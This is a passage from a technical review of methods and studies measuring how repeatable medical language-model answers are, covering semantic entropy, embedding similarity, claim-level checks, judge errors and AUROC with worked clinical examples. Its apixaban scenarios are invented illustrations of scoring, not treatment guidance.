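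Rescaling raises the similarity scores further. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran diagnostic cases 100 times each and converted the mean similarity S to (S + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives two unrelated texts a score of 0.5. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, applied the method to 15 questions about bird flu, adapted from Reddit discussions. They ran each question 30 times, so each score averages 435 pairs of answers. GPT-5 scored 0.932 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.968, which correspond to raw similarities of 0.864 and 0.936.

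Dalla Pria and colleagues also put each question in five other wordings, each asking for a particular style of reasoning. GPT-5 scored 0.962 for reproducibility, meaning consistency across wordings, which was higher than its score for repeating one wording. The two scores are not comparable, because the researchers calculated reproducibility by averaging the embeddings of the 30 answers to each wording and comparing only the five averages. Averaging cancels most of the differences between runs. If the wording had made no difference and the answers had otherwise varied as before, the averages would have scored above 0.99, so a score of 0.962 is compatible with wording having a real effect.

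Negation is a more dangerous weakness. A sentence and its opposite share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model can score them as similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get a high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested a sentence about a polar bear study that could help fight obesity. Most embedding models failed to score a paraphrase as clearly closer to the original sentence than its negation was.

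If five runs advise "Give apixaban tonight" and five advise "Do not give apixaban tonight", the mean similarity of their embeddings can be close to 1, even though only 20 of the 45 pairs of answers agree (0.44). Removing common words such as "the" before computing the embeddings can make this worse. Standard lists of such words often include "do" and "not", and removing those makes the two opposite instructions identical. Shyr and colleagues and Dalla Pria and colleagues both removed common words, though Dalla Pria and colleagues repeated the analysis with them left in.

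### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before it counts them. It relies on entailment: one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Ask the question several times. They used ten runs at a temperature of 1, and asked for a single brief but complete sentence.
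2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group. A language model receives the question and both answers, and judges whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Then it judges the same pair in the opposite direction.
4. If the entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to that group. If it does so for no group, start a new one.
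5. When every answer has a group, apply the entropy formula to the groups' shares.

The comparison has to include the question, because "seven days" on its own entails nothing. In the main version of the method, the token probabilities determine each group's share. A "discrete" version counts the answers in each group instead, so it works with commercial chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

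Here is the discrete version applied to five invented answers. The patient with the bleeding ulcer is due to go home tomorrow, two days after the bleed, and the question is when she should restart apixaban.

| Run | Answer | Comparison | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart apixaban seven days after the bleed. | None | A |
| 2 | She should wait a week after the bleed, then resume apixaban. | Entailment both ways with run 1 | A |
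| 3 | Resume apixaban tomorrow, before she goes home. | Contradicts run 1 | B |
| 4 | Hold apixaban for one week after the bleed, then start it again. | Entailment both ways with run 1 | A |
| 5 | Restart apixaban seven days after the bleed, at half the usual dose. | Entails run 1, but run 1 does not entail it; contradicts run 3 | C |

One group has three answers and the other two have one each, so the entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits. With word matching, all five answers would have counted as different, and the entropy would have been 2.32 bits.

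Comparing each new answer only with a group's first member saves work, and it is safe as long as two answers that match a third also match each other. This may not hold with a lenient judge. "About a week" might match both "five days" and "nine days", which don't match each other, so the groups would depend on which answer came first. Checking every pair reveals such cases, but it requires 45 comparisons for ten answers, each in both directions.

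### What counts as the same clinical answer

Run 5 shows how much the score depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, the half-dose answer joins the first group, so the score no longer reflects the difference in dose.

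*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion affect medical answers, uses a rule based on clinical content. Its instructions tell a model to group answers that recommend the same drug, drug class, diagnosis or management plan, whatever their level of detail. This is sensible when the question is which drug to give. When the question is when to give it, a judge who applied the "same drug" part literally would put all five answers together:

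| Rule for sameness | Sizes of the groups | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical words | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 |
| Each entails the other | 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 |
| One entails the other, no contradiction | 4, 1 | 0.72 |
| Same drug | 5 | 0 |

*Calibrated?* acknowledges that a set of answers can be grouped in several valid ways. A grouping rule can also be too strict. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998. The method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

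For clinical questions, a useful test is whether a clinician or patient who followed the two answers would do anything different that could affect the outcome:

| Difference | One run | Another run | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | "after a week" | "after seven days" | Yes |
| Dose | "5 mg twice a day" | "2.5 mg twice a day" | No |
| Urgency | "see your doctor this week" | "go to an emergency department now" | No |
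| Omitted warning | "restart on day seven" | "restart on day seven, and come back at once if your stools turn black" | No |

The difference in the last pair is the easiest to miss because the two answers do not contradict each other. Clinicians who design tests for medical models treat such features of an answer separately. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, has separate scores for reaching the core conclusion, giving precise numbers and avoiding omissions that would make the answer unsafe.

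Testers can do the same with repeated answers. Before the first run, they list the parts of the answer that matter, such as the action, dose, timing, urgency and essential warnings. They record each part for each run, with "not mentioned" as an option, and apply the fixed-choice formulas to each part separately. If seven runs in ten include the warning about black stools, its agreement rate is 0.70, even though no two runs conflict. In the five-run example, this method would show one dissenting run on timing and a different one on dose, which is more useful to a clinician than an entropy of 1.37 bits. The method takes more work, and it can't detect differences in parts nobody listed.

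### Errors by the automated judge

Researchers usually have a language model group the answers, because comparing thousands by hand would take too long. That model also makes mistakes. Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o questions from the British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, ten times each. Three specialists then checked the automated groups for 105 questions and found the grouping fully successful for only 30%. This standard is strict, since one misplaced answer in ten counts as a failure. The resulting scores still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but a tester can't assume that the groups behind any particular score are correct.

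Even rare mistakes by the judge can create apparent disagreement. Suppose the judge wrongly separates two equivalent answers 5% of the time, independently for each comparison. If all ten answers to a question mean the same thing, the judge compares nine of them with the first, and the chance of at least one false split is 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37. More than a third of questions with consistent answers would then appear to have some disagreement, with an entropy of at least 0.47 bits. The opposite mistake would merge answers that differ in meaning.

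A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. Buskila had the automated grader score some answers five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.94 on one set of questions, which means that about 94% of the variation in scores came from real differences between answers and the rest from the grader. It was only 0.69 on the other set, which was about medicines. The samples were small (22 and 25 answers) and the grader judged correctness, not sameness, but a judge of sameness could be inconsistent in the same way.

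Penny-Dimri and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0, which reduces this variation but does not correct mistakes the judge makes every time. Researchers can estimate those mistakes by testing the judge on pairs of answers that clinicians have already labelled as the same or different, including a few with changed doses and added negations. The share it gets wrong shows how much of the measured disagreement could come from the judge.

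### Checking long answers claim by claim

Repeated long answers can agree on most claims and differ on one. A single score for the whole text does not show this. If two long answers had to entail each other in full to be grouped together, almost every run would end up in its own group.

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of one main answer against N further runs. In the version for which Manakul and colleagues use a language model as judge, the model reads one further run and then answers the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

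score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

Suppose the main answer includes "Restart apixaban after seven days". If 12 of 20 further runs support this, 7 do not and 1 is unclear, the sentence scores 7.5/20 ≈ 0.38. The next sentence recommends a drug that reduces stomach acid. Only 4 runs mention it, so it scores 16/20 = 0.80, though it might well be good advice. A high score can mean that the other runs contradict the sentence or merely omit it, and the tester has to read them to find out which. Another version of SelfCheckGPT uses a classifier trained to recognise contradictions.

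The check also scores only the sentences in the main answer, so it can't detect what that answer leaves out. For example, it would miss a warning that appears in 19 of the other 20 runs but not in the main answer. To find missing warnings, a tester can treat each run as the main answer in turn, or list the essential warnings beforehand, as described above.

Farquhar and colleagues use a different procedure for long texts, because a model that rewrites a passage may mention other facts or put them in another order. They have a language model split the passage into factual claims and write six questions that each claim could answer. A claim about apixaban might lead to "How long after the bleed should the drug restart?" The original model then answers each question three times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its six questions, counting the original claim as one of the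 answers. For 150 claims from 21 short biographies, this took 2,700 new answers. The researchers found that poorly targeted questions were the main source of errors. The procedure measures how consistent the model's answers are when asked about a claim directly, but not how often the claim would appear in an answer to the patient's own question.

Averaging scores over a whole answer can hide disagreement about a single claim, which is the problem claim-by-claim checking was meant to solve. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, point out that two mathematical solutions can share their intermediate reasoning and still diverge at the last step. The same can happen with a dose calculation. If nine sentences score 0 and the one with the final dose scores 0.9, the average is a reassuring 0.09. It therefore helps to report the highest sentence score along with the average.

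### Identical wording, same meaning and correctness

Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, measured wording, meaning and correctness separately. Twelve models wrote clinical notes from transcripts of 112 role-played consultations, ten times each, with the temperature at 0. For wording, the researchers counted the pairs of notes that were identical, character for character. For meaning, they used BERTScore between the runs. For correctness, they used BERTScore between each note and one that an expert had written. The table gives the median results for six of the models:

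| Model | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100 | 85.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |

Llama 3.2 1B typically wrote exactly the same note all ten times, but its notes were the furthest from the experts', while the closest came from GPT-4o mini, which typically wrote ten different notes. A hospital that chose among the twelve models by how often their output was identical could therefore have picked the one with the worst notes.

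The first column mostly reflects how the companies served the models, because sampling adds no variation at temperature 0. The other two columns share the weaknesses of embeddings. All twelve models scored above 96 for similarity between runs, and Carandang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the notes was relatively consistent. But the average could be this high even if a few notes dropped an allergy or reversed a finding. The last column measures similarity to an expert's note, which is weaker evidence than checking the facts. A note that recorded 50 mg of a drug when the doctor had said 5 mg could score almost as high as a correct one.

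## How much clinical answers vary when the question is repeated

Depending on the study, a language model either gives the same clinical advice on almost every run or reverses it in about a quarter of repeats. Repeatability concerns only how much the answers of a single model or doctor vary when the same question is repeated, but papers often report this alongside how much answers differ between models or doctors.

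### Four hospital decisions

Landon and colleagues measured both in a study published in October 2025. They wrote three short cases in addition to the anticoagulant case, and in March and April 2025 they put each one to the same six models five times. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine. The five general-purpose models belong to an earlier generation, so the results are now out of date.

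| Decision | Models that changed their answer | Runs against the same model's majority | Majority advice of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a man with heart failure and anaemia | 4 of 6 | 6 of 30 | 4 transfuse, 2 wait |
| Restart apixaban before discharge | 4 of 6 | 6 of 30 | 3 restart, 3 hold |
| Discharge a man whose kidney test has worsened | 2 of 6 | 2 of 30 | 3 discharge, 3 keep in |
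| Give a substitute anticoagulant around a procedure | 2 of 6 | 4 of 30 | 1 yes, 5 no |

The two middle columns show variation within one model, and the last column shows variation between models. In the transfusion case, the patient's haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, was 6.9, just below the usual transfusion threshold of 7. The models that favoured a transfusion relied on the threshold, while the others stressed the risk of overloading him with fluid.

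Across the four cases, 18 of the 120 runs (15%) disagreed with the majority of the same model's answers. Two clinicians who gave the same model one of these cases would have received opposite advice more often, about 25% of the time. The rate is higher for pairs because when five runs split three to two, two of the five runs (40%) are in the minority, but six of the ten possible pairs (60%) disagree.

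Grok 3 changed its answer in all four cases, while OpenEvidence never changed its answer. But OpenEvidence was the only model that did not mention the patient's stroke risk in the anticoagulant case. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharge in all five runs of the kidney case and consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

Landon and colleagues deliberately chose cases without a settled answer, so these rates don't represent clinical questions in general. They also counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so some of the reversals may have been between two weak preferences. With five runs per case, the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

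### Steady scores, changing answers

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can see whether a change in an answer also changes the score. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked three early models the same 335 multiple-choice questions five times over three months. They collected the answers in late 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

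GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on all five attempts, which looks very stable. But between 21% and 24% of its answers changed from each attempt to the next, according to the paper's counts of each kind of change. (For the last pair of attempts the paper also gives a figure of 33%, but its counts for that pair cover only 305 of the 335 questions.)

The score stayed level because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the third and fourth attempts, 81 answers changed, but the score fell by only three. Of those answers, 20 went from wrong to right, 23 went from right to wrong, and 38 went from one wrong option to another. Over all five attempts, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer every time to only 61% of the questions. The steady average would have been little help to a student checking one particular answer.

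GPT-4 was more accurate, at 80% to 82%, and more consistent, giving the same answer every time on 79% of questions. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was the least accurate of the three, at 51% to 54%, but gave the same answer every time on 81% of questions.

Newer models can show the same pattern. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) reports scores out of 15 for several models on 54 cases, with three runs per case. GPT-5.1's average score of 12.9 was in the middle of the group, but the standard deviation of its three scores on the same case averaged 2.69, compared with 1.36 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.03 to 1.13 for the rest. In one case, its best and worst answers were 11 points apart. The researchers regarded a difference of 1.5 points as clinically important.

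### Cases that a model solves only sometimes

Average accuracy can also rise while the answers become less repeatable. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms from an online community. Each model answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1, choosing between emergency care, an ordinary medical appointment and self-care at home. Two physicians had agreed on the correct answers.

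The table compares the oldest model with o4-mini-high, a reasoning model from April 2025:

| Model | Right on all ten runs | Right on some runs | Never right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 cases (40%) | 5 cases (11%) | 22 cases (49%) | 45% |
| o4-mini-high | 21 cases (47%) | 20 cases (44%) | 4 cases (9%) | 69% |

Average accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with o4-mini-high than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the number of cases answered correctly in every run rose only from 18 to 21. Most of the gain came from cases that GPT-3.5 Turbo never solved and o4-mini-high solved sometimes. In the 20 cases where o4-mini-high was right in some runs and wrong in others, it was right in exactly half of the runs.

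The self-care cases explain much of the difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo never recommended self-care in the 13 cases where it was the right answer, while o4-mini-high did so in 48% of runs. A model that always sends people to a doctor gives the same wrong answer to these cases every time. Once it starts recommending self-care in some of them, its accuracy improves and its answers begin to vary.

Kopka and colleagues found no clear trend in repeatability from older to newer models. GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.65 with reasoning and 0.68 without, while GPT-5.2 had 0.85 and 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. GPT-4.5-preview was the most repeatable, at 0.97, and for each case it was right on all ten runs or wrong on all ten. But neither it nor GPT-5.2 without reasoning ever recommended self-care when that was the right answer.

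### Thirty runs of each question

More runs can reveal rare answers. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about the use of X-rays in orthodontics to ChatGPT-4, 30 times each. They collected the 900 short answers in March 2025 from two accounts, at three times of day, starting a new chat for every run. Two experts graded each answer as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and a third settled their disagreements.

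Of the 30 questions, seven were answered correctly on all 30 runs, four partly correctly on all 30, and four incorrectly on all 30. The other 15 received different grades on different runs. The study's reported accuracy of 34.1% counts only fully correct answers. Another 41% of answers were graded partly correct, meaning that they either left something out or contained a significant error. Counting these as correct would have raised accuracy to 75%.

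For 13 of the 15 questions with mixed grades, the grades varied only between neighbouring levels, such as partly correct and correct. The other two received both fully correct and fully incorrect answers. One was about how a patient should bite during a panoramic X-ray. ChatGPT-4 answered it incorrectly 29 times and correctly once, so anyone who saw only the correct answer would have misjudged the model's reliability on that question.

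Two runs of the same question received the same grade about 82% of the time. Morales Morillo and colleagues report 93.8% agreement, which is higher because their measure gives partial credit for adjacent grades. Both figures compare grades within one model, not the content of the answers, so two incorrect answers count as agreement even if one recommends too many X-rays and the other too few.

### Medication reviews for real patients

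When a second model grades the answers, some of the apparent variation may come from the grader. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) estimated the grader's variation separately from that of the model being graded. Their system searched the coded health records of patients in north-west England for unsafe prescribing and proposed what to do about it. It used gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to run. An expert clinician assessed its output for 277 patients.

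The researchers then ran the system ten times per patient, and an automated scorer compared each output with the clinician's judgements on a scale from 0 to 1. For the average patient, the standard deviation of the system's scores was 0.192, and the best and worst of the ten runs were 0.55 apart. The scorer's standard deviation was only 0.041. Because variances (the squares of standard deviations) add up, the scorer accounted for roughly 5% of the variation. Nearly all the rest came from real differences between the system's reviews.

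Only 27 of 190 patients had highly consistent scores, with a standard deviation below 0.1. Decisions to flag a patient were more stable. If one run flagged a patient, another did too 96.4% of the time, but if one run did not flag a patient, another agreed only 62.9% of the time. A general practice that ran the system twice could expect most warnings from the first run to reappear in the second, but more than a third of the patients without a warning would receive one. The sample included many high-risk patients, so these rates might differ in an ordinary practice.

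The repeated runs also cast doubt on the system's reported accuracy. In 95.7% of patients, the clinician had agreed with the system about whether there was a problem. From the repeat rates, Normand and colleagues calculated that a new set of runs would match the clinician's verdicts in only 87.8%. They attribute the gap to anchoring, since the clinician could see the system's output while judging each patient. The calculation is rough because the 62.9% comes from patients the system had not flagged but is applied to patients in whom the clinician found no problem, and the two groups were not exactly the same.

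### Newer models, from near-unanimity to frequent changes

Some newer models answer very consistently even on difficult decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Each case offered two medically reasonable recommendations, and each model answered it ten times at a temperature of 1. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases.

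The 2026 study and the one by Landon and colleagues both used cases on which doctors disagree, so the lack of a settled answer can't by itself explain why the earlier models gave much less consistent answers. The 2026 study used newer models and fuller cases, which stated the patient's or family's wishes, spelled out both options and made it hard to postpone the decision. Landon and colleagues used brief notes like those a busy doctor might type, and suggested that richer context might reduce the variation. Nobody has yet run both sets of cases on the same models, which would help to separate these explanations.

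General questions from patients also get repeatable answers. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026), in *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, put 79 such questions to three chatbots five times each, around the end of 2025. The two surgeons judged all five answers clinically equivalent on 96.2% of the questions for each of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and on 88.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. They had excluded questions whose answer depends on the individual patient, which probably raised the agreement rates.

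Models of the same generation varied much more when choosing a treatment for a particular patient. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) covers 107 patients with cancers of the liver, bile ducts or pancreas. Researchers asked each model for a treatment recommendation four times and compared the later answers with the first. On average, 12.8% of the later recommendations differed for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for the older GPT-4o. A model's repeatability therefore depends on the clinical task. GPT-5.2 was very consistent on ethical dilemmas and lung cancer questions but changed more than a fifth of its treatment recommendations for these patients.

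Consistency also varies widely across other studies of cancer treatment. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (2026), all three runs agreed for 61 of 90 combinations of a case and a guideline (68%). *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026), a review, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent on every head and neck cancer case. Such percentages are hard to compare when the number of runs differs. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all give that answer 73% of the time, but ten runs will all give it 35% of the time.

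Answers may vary more in complex cases. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* (2026) reports on models that assessed medical liability cases. Repeated requests led to conflicting conclusions in five of 27 groups, and four of those five concerned the most complex cases. These numbers are too small to estimate the size of the effect.

The answer format also affects consistency. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, asked four models 1,080 questions about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in five rounds. When a question had a single correct option, the models gave the same answer in all five rounds 93% to 95% of the time. When several options could be correct, they did so 72% to 84% of the time. We would expect this drop if a model has to decide on each option separately. If it were consistent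 on each of five options 96% of the time, independently, its full answer would be the same only 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% of the time. Zhong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so a higher temperature might have produced more variation.

### How clinicians compare

Doctors disagree with one another and with themselves, so a model that sometimes changes its answer is not necessarily less consistent than a doctor. A fair comparison has to measure the same thing in both. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with 137 primary-care physicians who had taken the same survey in 2017. The survey described two patients and asked how likely the physician would be to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services, on a scale from 1 to 5.

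For a 40-minute visit, the median standard deviation of the models' ratings was about 0.4 for both patients, while the physicians' was 0.77 for one and 0.86 for the other. When only five minutes were available for prevention, the models' rose to about 0.55 and the physicians' to 1.39 and 1.33, so the models varied less than half as much.

However, the physicians' figures measure variation between 137 people, not whether any one physician would give the same ratings again. Each model answered as 137 invented physicians of different ages, sexes and types of practice, so its figures combine the effects of repetition and changing roles. Repetition alone should cause no more variation than the two together, so the models were probably fairly repeatable. They were also more uniform than the physicians in what they left out. Only 8.8% of the simulated physicians were likely to raise the lifestyle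 services on which real physicians were divided, such as advice on diet and exercise, compared with 38% of the real ones.

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which the same surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases on two occasions. In 13 of the cases, between 10% and 29% of the opinions changed. The share was below 10% in two cases and at least 30% in the other four. By the same measure, the models that Landon and colleagues tested reversed their advice in 13% to 33% of pairs of runs, depending on the case. The models therefore changed their advice about as often as the surgeons did, although the cases were different and the surgeons had time to learn something new between the two occasions.

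Obstetricians also agree with themselves more than with each other. Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015), in *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, gave 30 obstetricians written cases of severe bleeding after childbirth. Without telling them, the researchers had based two of each doctor's four cases on patients whom that doctor had treated at least a year earlier, and two on colleagues' patients. They then compared the final treatment each doctor chose on paper with the one the patient had actually received. The table sets the results beside those of Landon and colleagues:

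| Respondents | Disagreement within one respondent | Disagreement between respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 obstetricians, five possible treatments | 18% | 52% |
| Six models, two possible answers | 25% | 52% |

For the models, the last column is the share of pairs of models whose majority recommendations conflicted. The rows are similar partly by coincidence, because five options leave more room for disagreement than two. The obstetricians' 18% is also not a pure test of repetition, because it compares a decision in a real emergency with one on paper, and one of the treatments had become more common in the meantime. Only one of the 30 obstetricians correctly identified both of their own cases, so memory probably did not inflate the agreement much.

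Clinicians also vary when they repeat less dramatic decisions. In *A computed tomography based survey study*, clinicians judged three times whether to operate on the same patients with pelvic fractures caused by fragile bones. The average kappa for agreement between a clinician's own judgments was 0.58 in the experienced group and 0.51 in the inexperienced group, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Doctors' disagreement with each other does not predict which questions will make a model change its answer. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, 25 physicians each answered 50 dilemmas once, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The average correlation between how evenly a case split the physicians and how much the models' answers varied was −0.005, which is practically zero. A patient who put one of these divisive cases to the same model ten times would usually get the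 same recommendation nine or ten times and see no sign that doctors disagree.

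## How well disagreement identifies wrong answers

On most sets of medical questions, wrong answers vary more between runs than right ones, but the difference ranges from large to barely detectable.

### AUROC and calibration

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".) A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose a tester asks a model eight questions ten times each, checks the modal answers against an answer key, and treats low agreement as a sign of risk:

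| Modal answer | Agreement rates |
|---|---|
| Right (5 questions) | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Wrong (3 questions) | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 |

Pairing each of the three wrong answers with each of the five right ones gives 15 pairs. The wrong answer with 0.5 agreement ranks below all five right ones, which makes five correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.7 adds four. The one at 1.0 ties with two right answers, and each tie counts as half, so it adds one. The AUROC is therefore 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

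Calibration is how closely the score matches the observed share of correct answers. A clinician might take an agreement rate of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right. In the example, the average agreement rate is 0.81 but only five of the eight answers (0.63) are right, so the agreement rate overstates accuracy. Researchers often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they group answers with similar scores and average the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by group size. The five answers with agreement of at least 0.8 average 0.94 agreement and 0.80 accuracy. The other three average 0.60 agreement and 0.33 accuracy. The ECE is therefore 5/8 × 0.14 + 3/8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.19, where 0 would be perfect.

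AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the tester halved every agreement rate, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the calibration would change. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than a low AUROC. With enough graded answers, a tester can measure what share of answers is right at each score and convert new scores to those shares. This can't improve the AUROC if the scores stay in the same order.

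A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful warning either, because that also depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a system flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which amounts to an AUROC of 0.70. For 100 answers, the results would be:

| Wrong answers in 100 | Answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Share of other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 75% | 33% |
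| 10 | 24 | 25% | 5% |

With the more accurate model, three out of four warnings are false alarms.

### The 2024 experiment on semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment that made semantic entropy a standard method. They asked six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families 400 test questions from each of five sets. One set, BioASQ, comes from an annual biomedical question-answering challenge. The others cover trivia, general knowledge, Google searches and school arithmetic. The researchers left out the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had these passages.

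The researchers computed the entropy from ten runs per question and judged accuracy on a separate answer, produced at a temperature of 0.1. In one biomedical example, they asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. The model answered that it inhibits a signalling pathway, and its answers in the other runs included roles in cell movement, genetic recombination and the breakdown of fats. The entropy was high, so the method correctly predicted a confabulation.

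Averaged over all 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Comparing it with wording entropy shows how much grouping answers by meaning helps. The trained classifier did worse still on subjects that differed from its training questions, while semantic entropy needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because some of the wrong answers were consistent errors. But these averages mix biomedicine with trivia and arithmetic, so they do not show how well the method works in medicine.

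### Diagnosis, treatment and medical specialties

An early test on open-ended clinical questions used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Researchers gave each model patient scenarios from the US licensing exam (with the answer options removed), published case reports and a new set of hospital cases. The models answered each question 15 times. Two physicians graded each final answer, and a third settled disagreements. Testoni and Calixto (2025) set out to extend this test in *Mind the Gap*.

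The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The average similarity of the answers' embeddings had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, depending on the model. When GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.74, but the counts were much better calibrated. Embedding similarities clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, although the models' accuracy on the three sets ranged from 14% to 69%. A clinic with enough graded cases could convert the similarities into realistic probabilities, but the counts are the safer choice for a clinic without them.

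Disagreement was usually better at identifying wrong diagnoses than wrong treatments. The table gives the AUROC of the best agreement measure for each model:

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

One possible reason is that several treatments may be acceptable, but the answer key accepts only the best one. A model that alternates between two reasonable drugs then looks uncertain both when its graded answer is the preferred drug and when it isn't. Another possible reason is that training text may contain more about diagnosis than about treatment. Neither reason explains why Llama 3 was an exception.

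Testoni and Calixto tested ten newer open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties, with ten runs per question. At a temperature of 1, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Accuracy predicted AUROC poorly. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 42% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.87, while the reasoning model s1.1-32B answered 84% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.85. These AUROCs may be higher than repetition alone would give, because the researchers shuffled the answer options before every run. With a fixed order, a model that guesses by favouring option B would keep giving the same answer, but shuffling makes its answers vary.

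The AUROC also varied by specialty. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.95 in clinical psychology, 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology, 0.71 in laboratory science and 0.50 in speech and language pathology. All the models scored close to chance in speech and language pathology, and GPT-4.1 got 31% there but at least 87% in every other specialty, so the questions or the answer key may be faulty. Some of the other differences could be due to chance, because it takes more questions to measure the AUROC reliably when a model makes few mistakes. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the 106 psychology questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.95 is based on only six or seven wrong answers.

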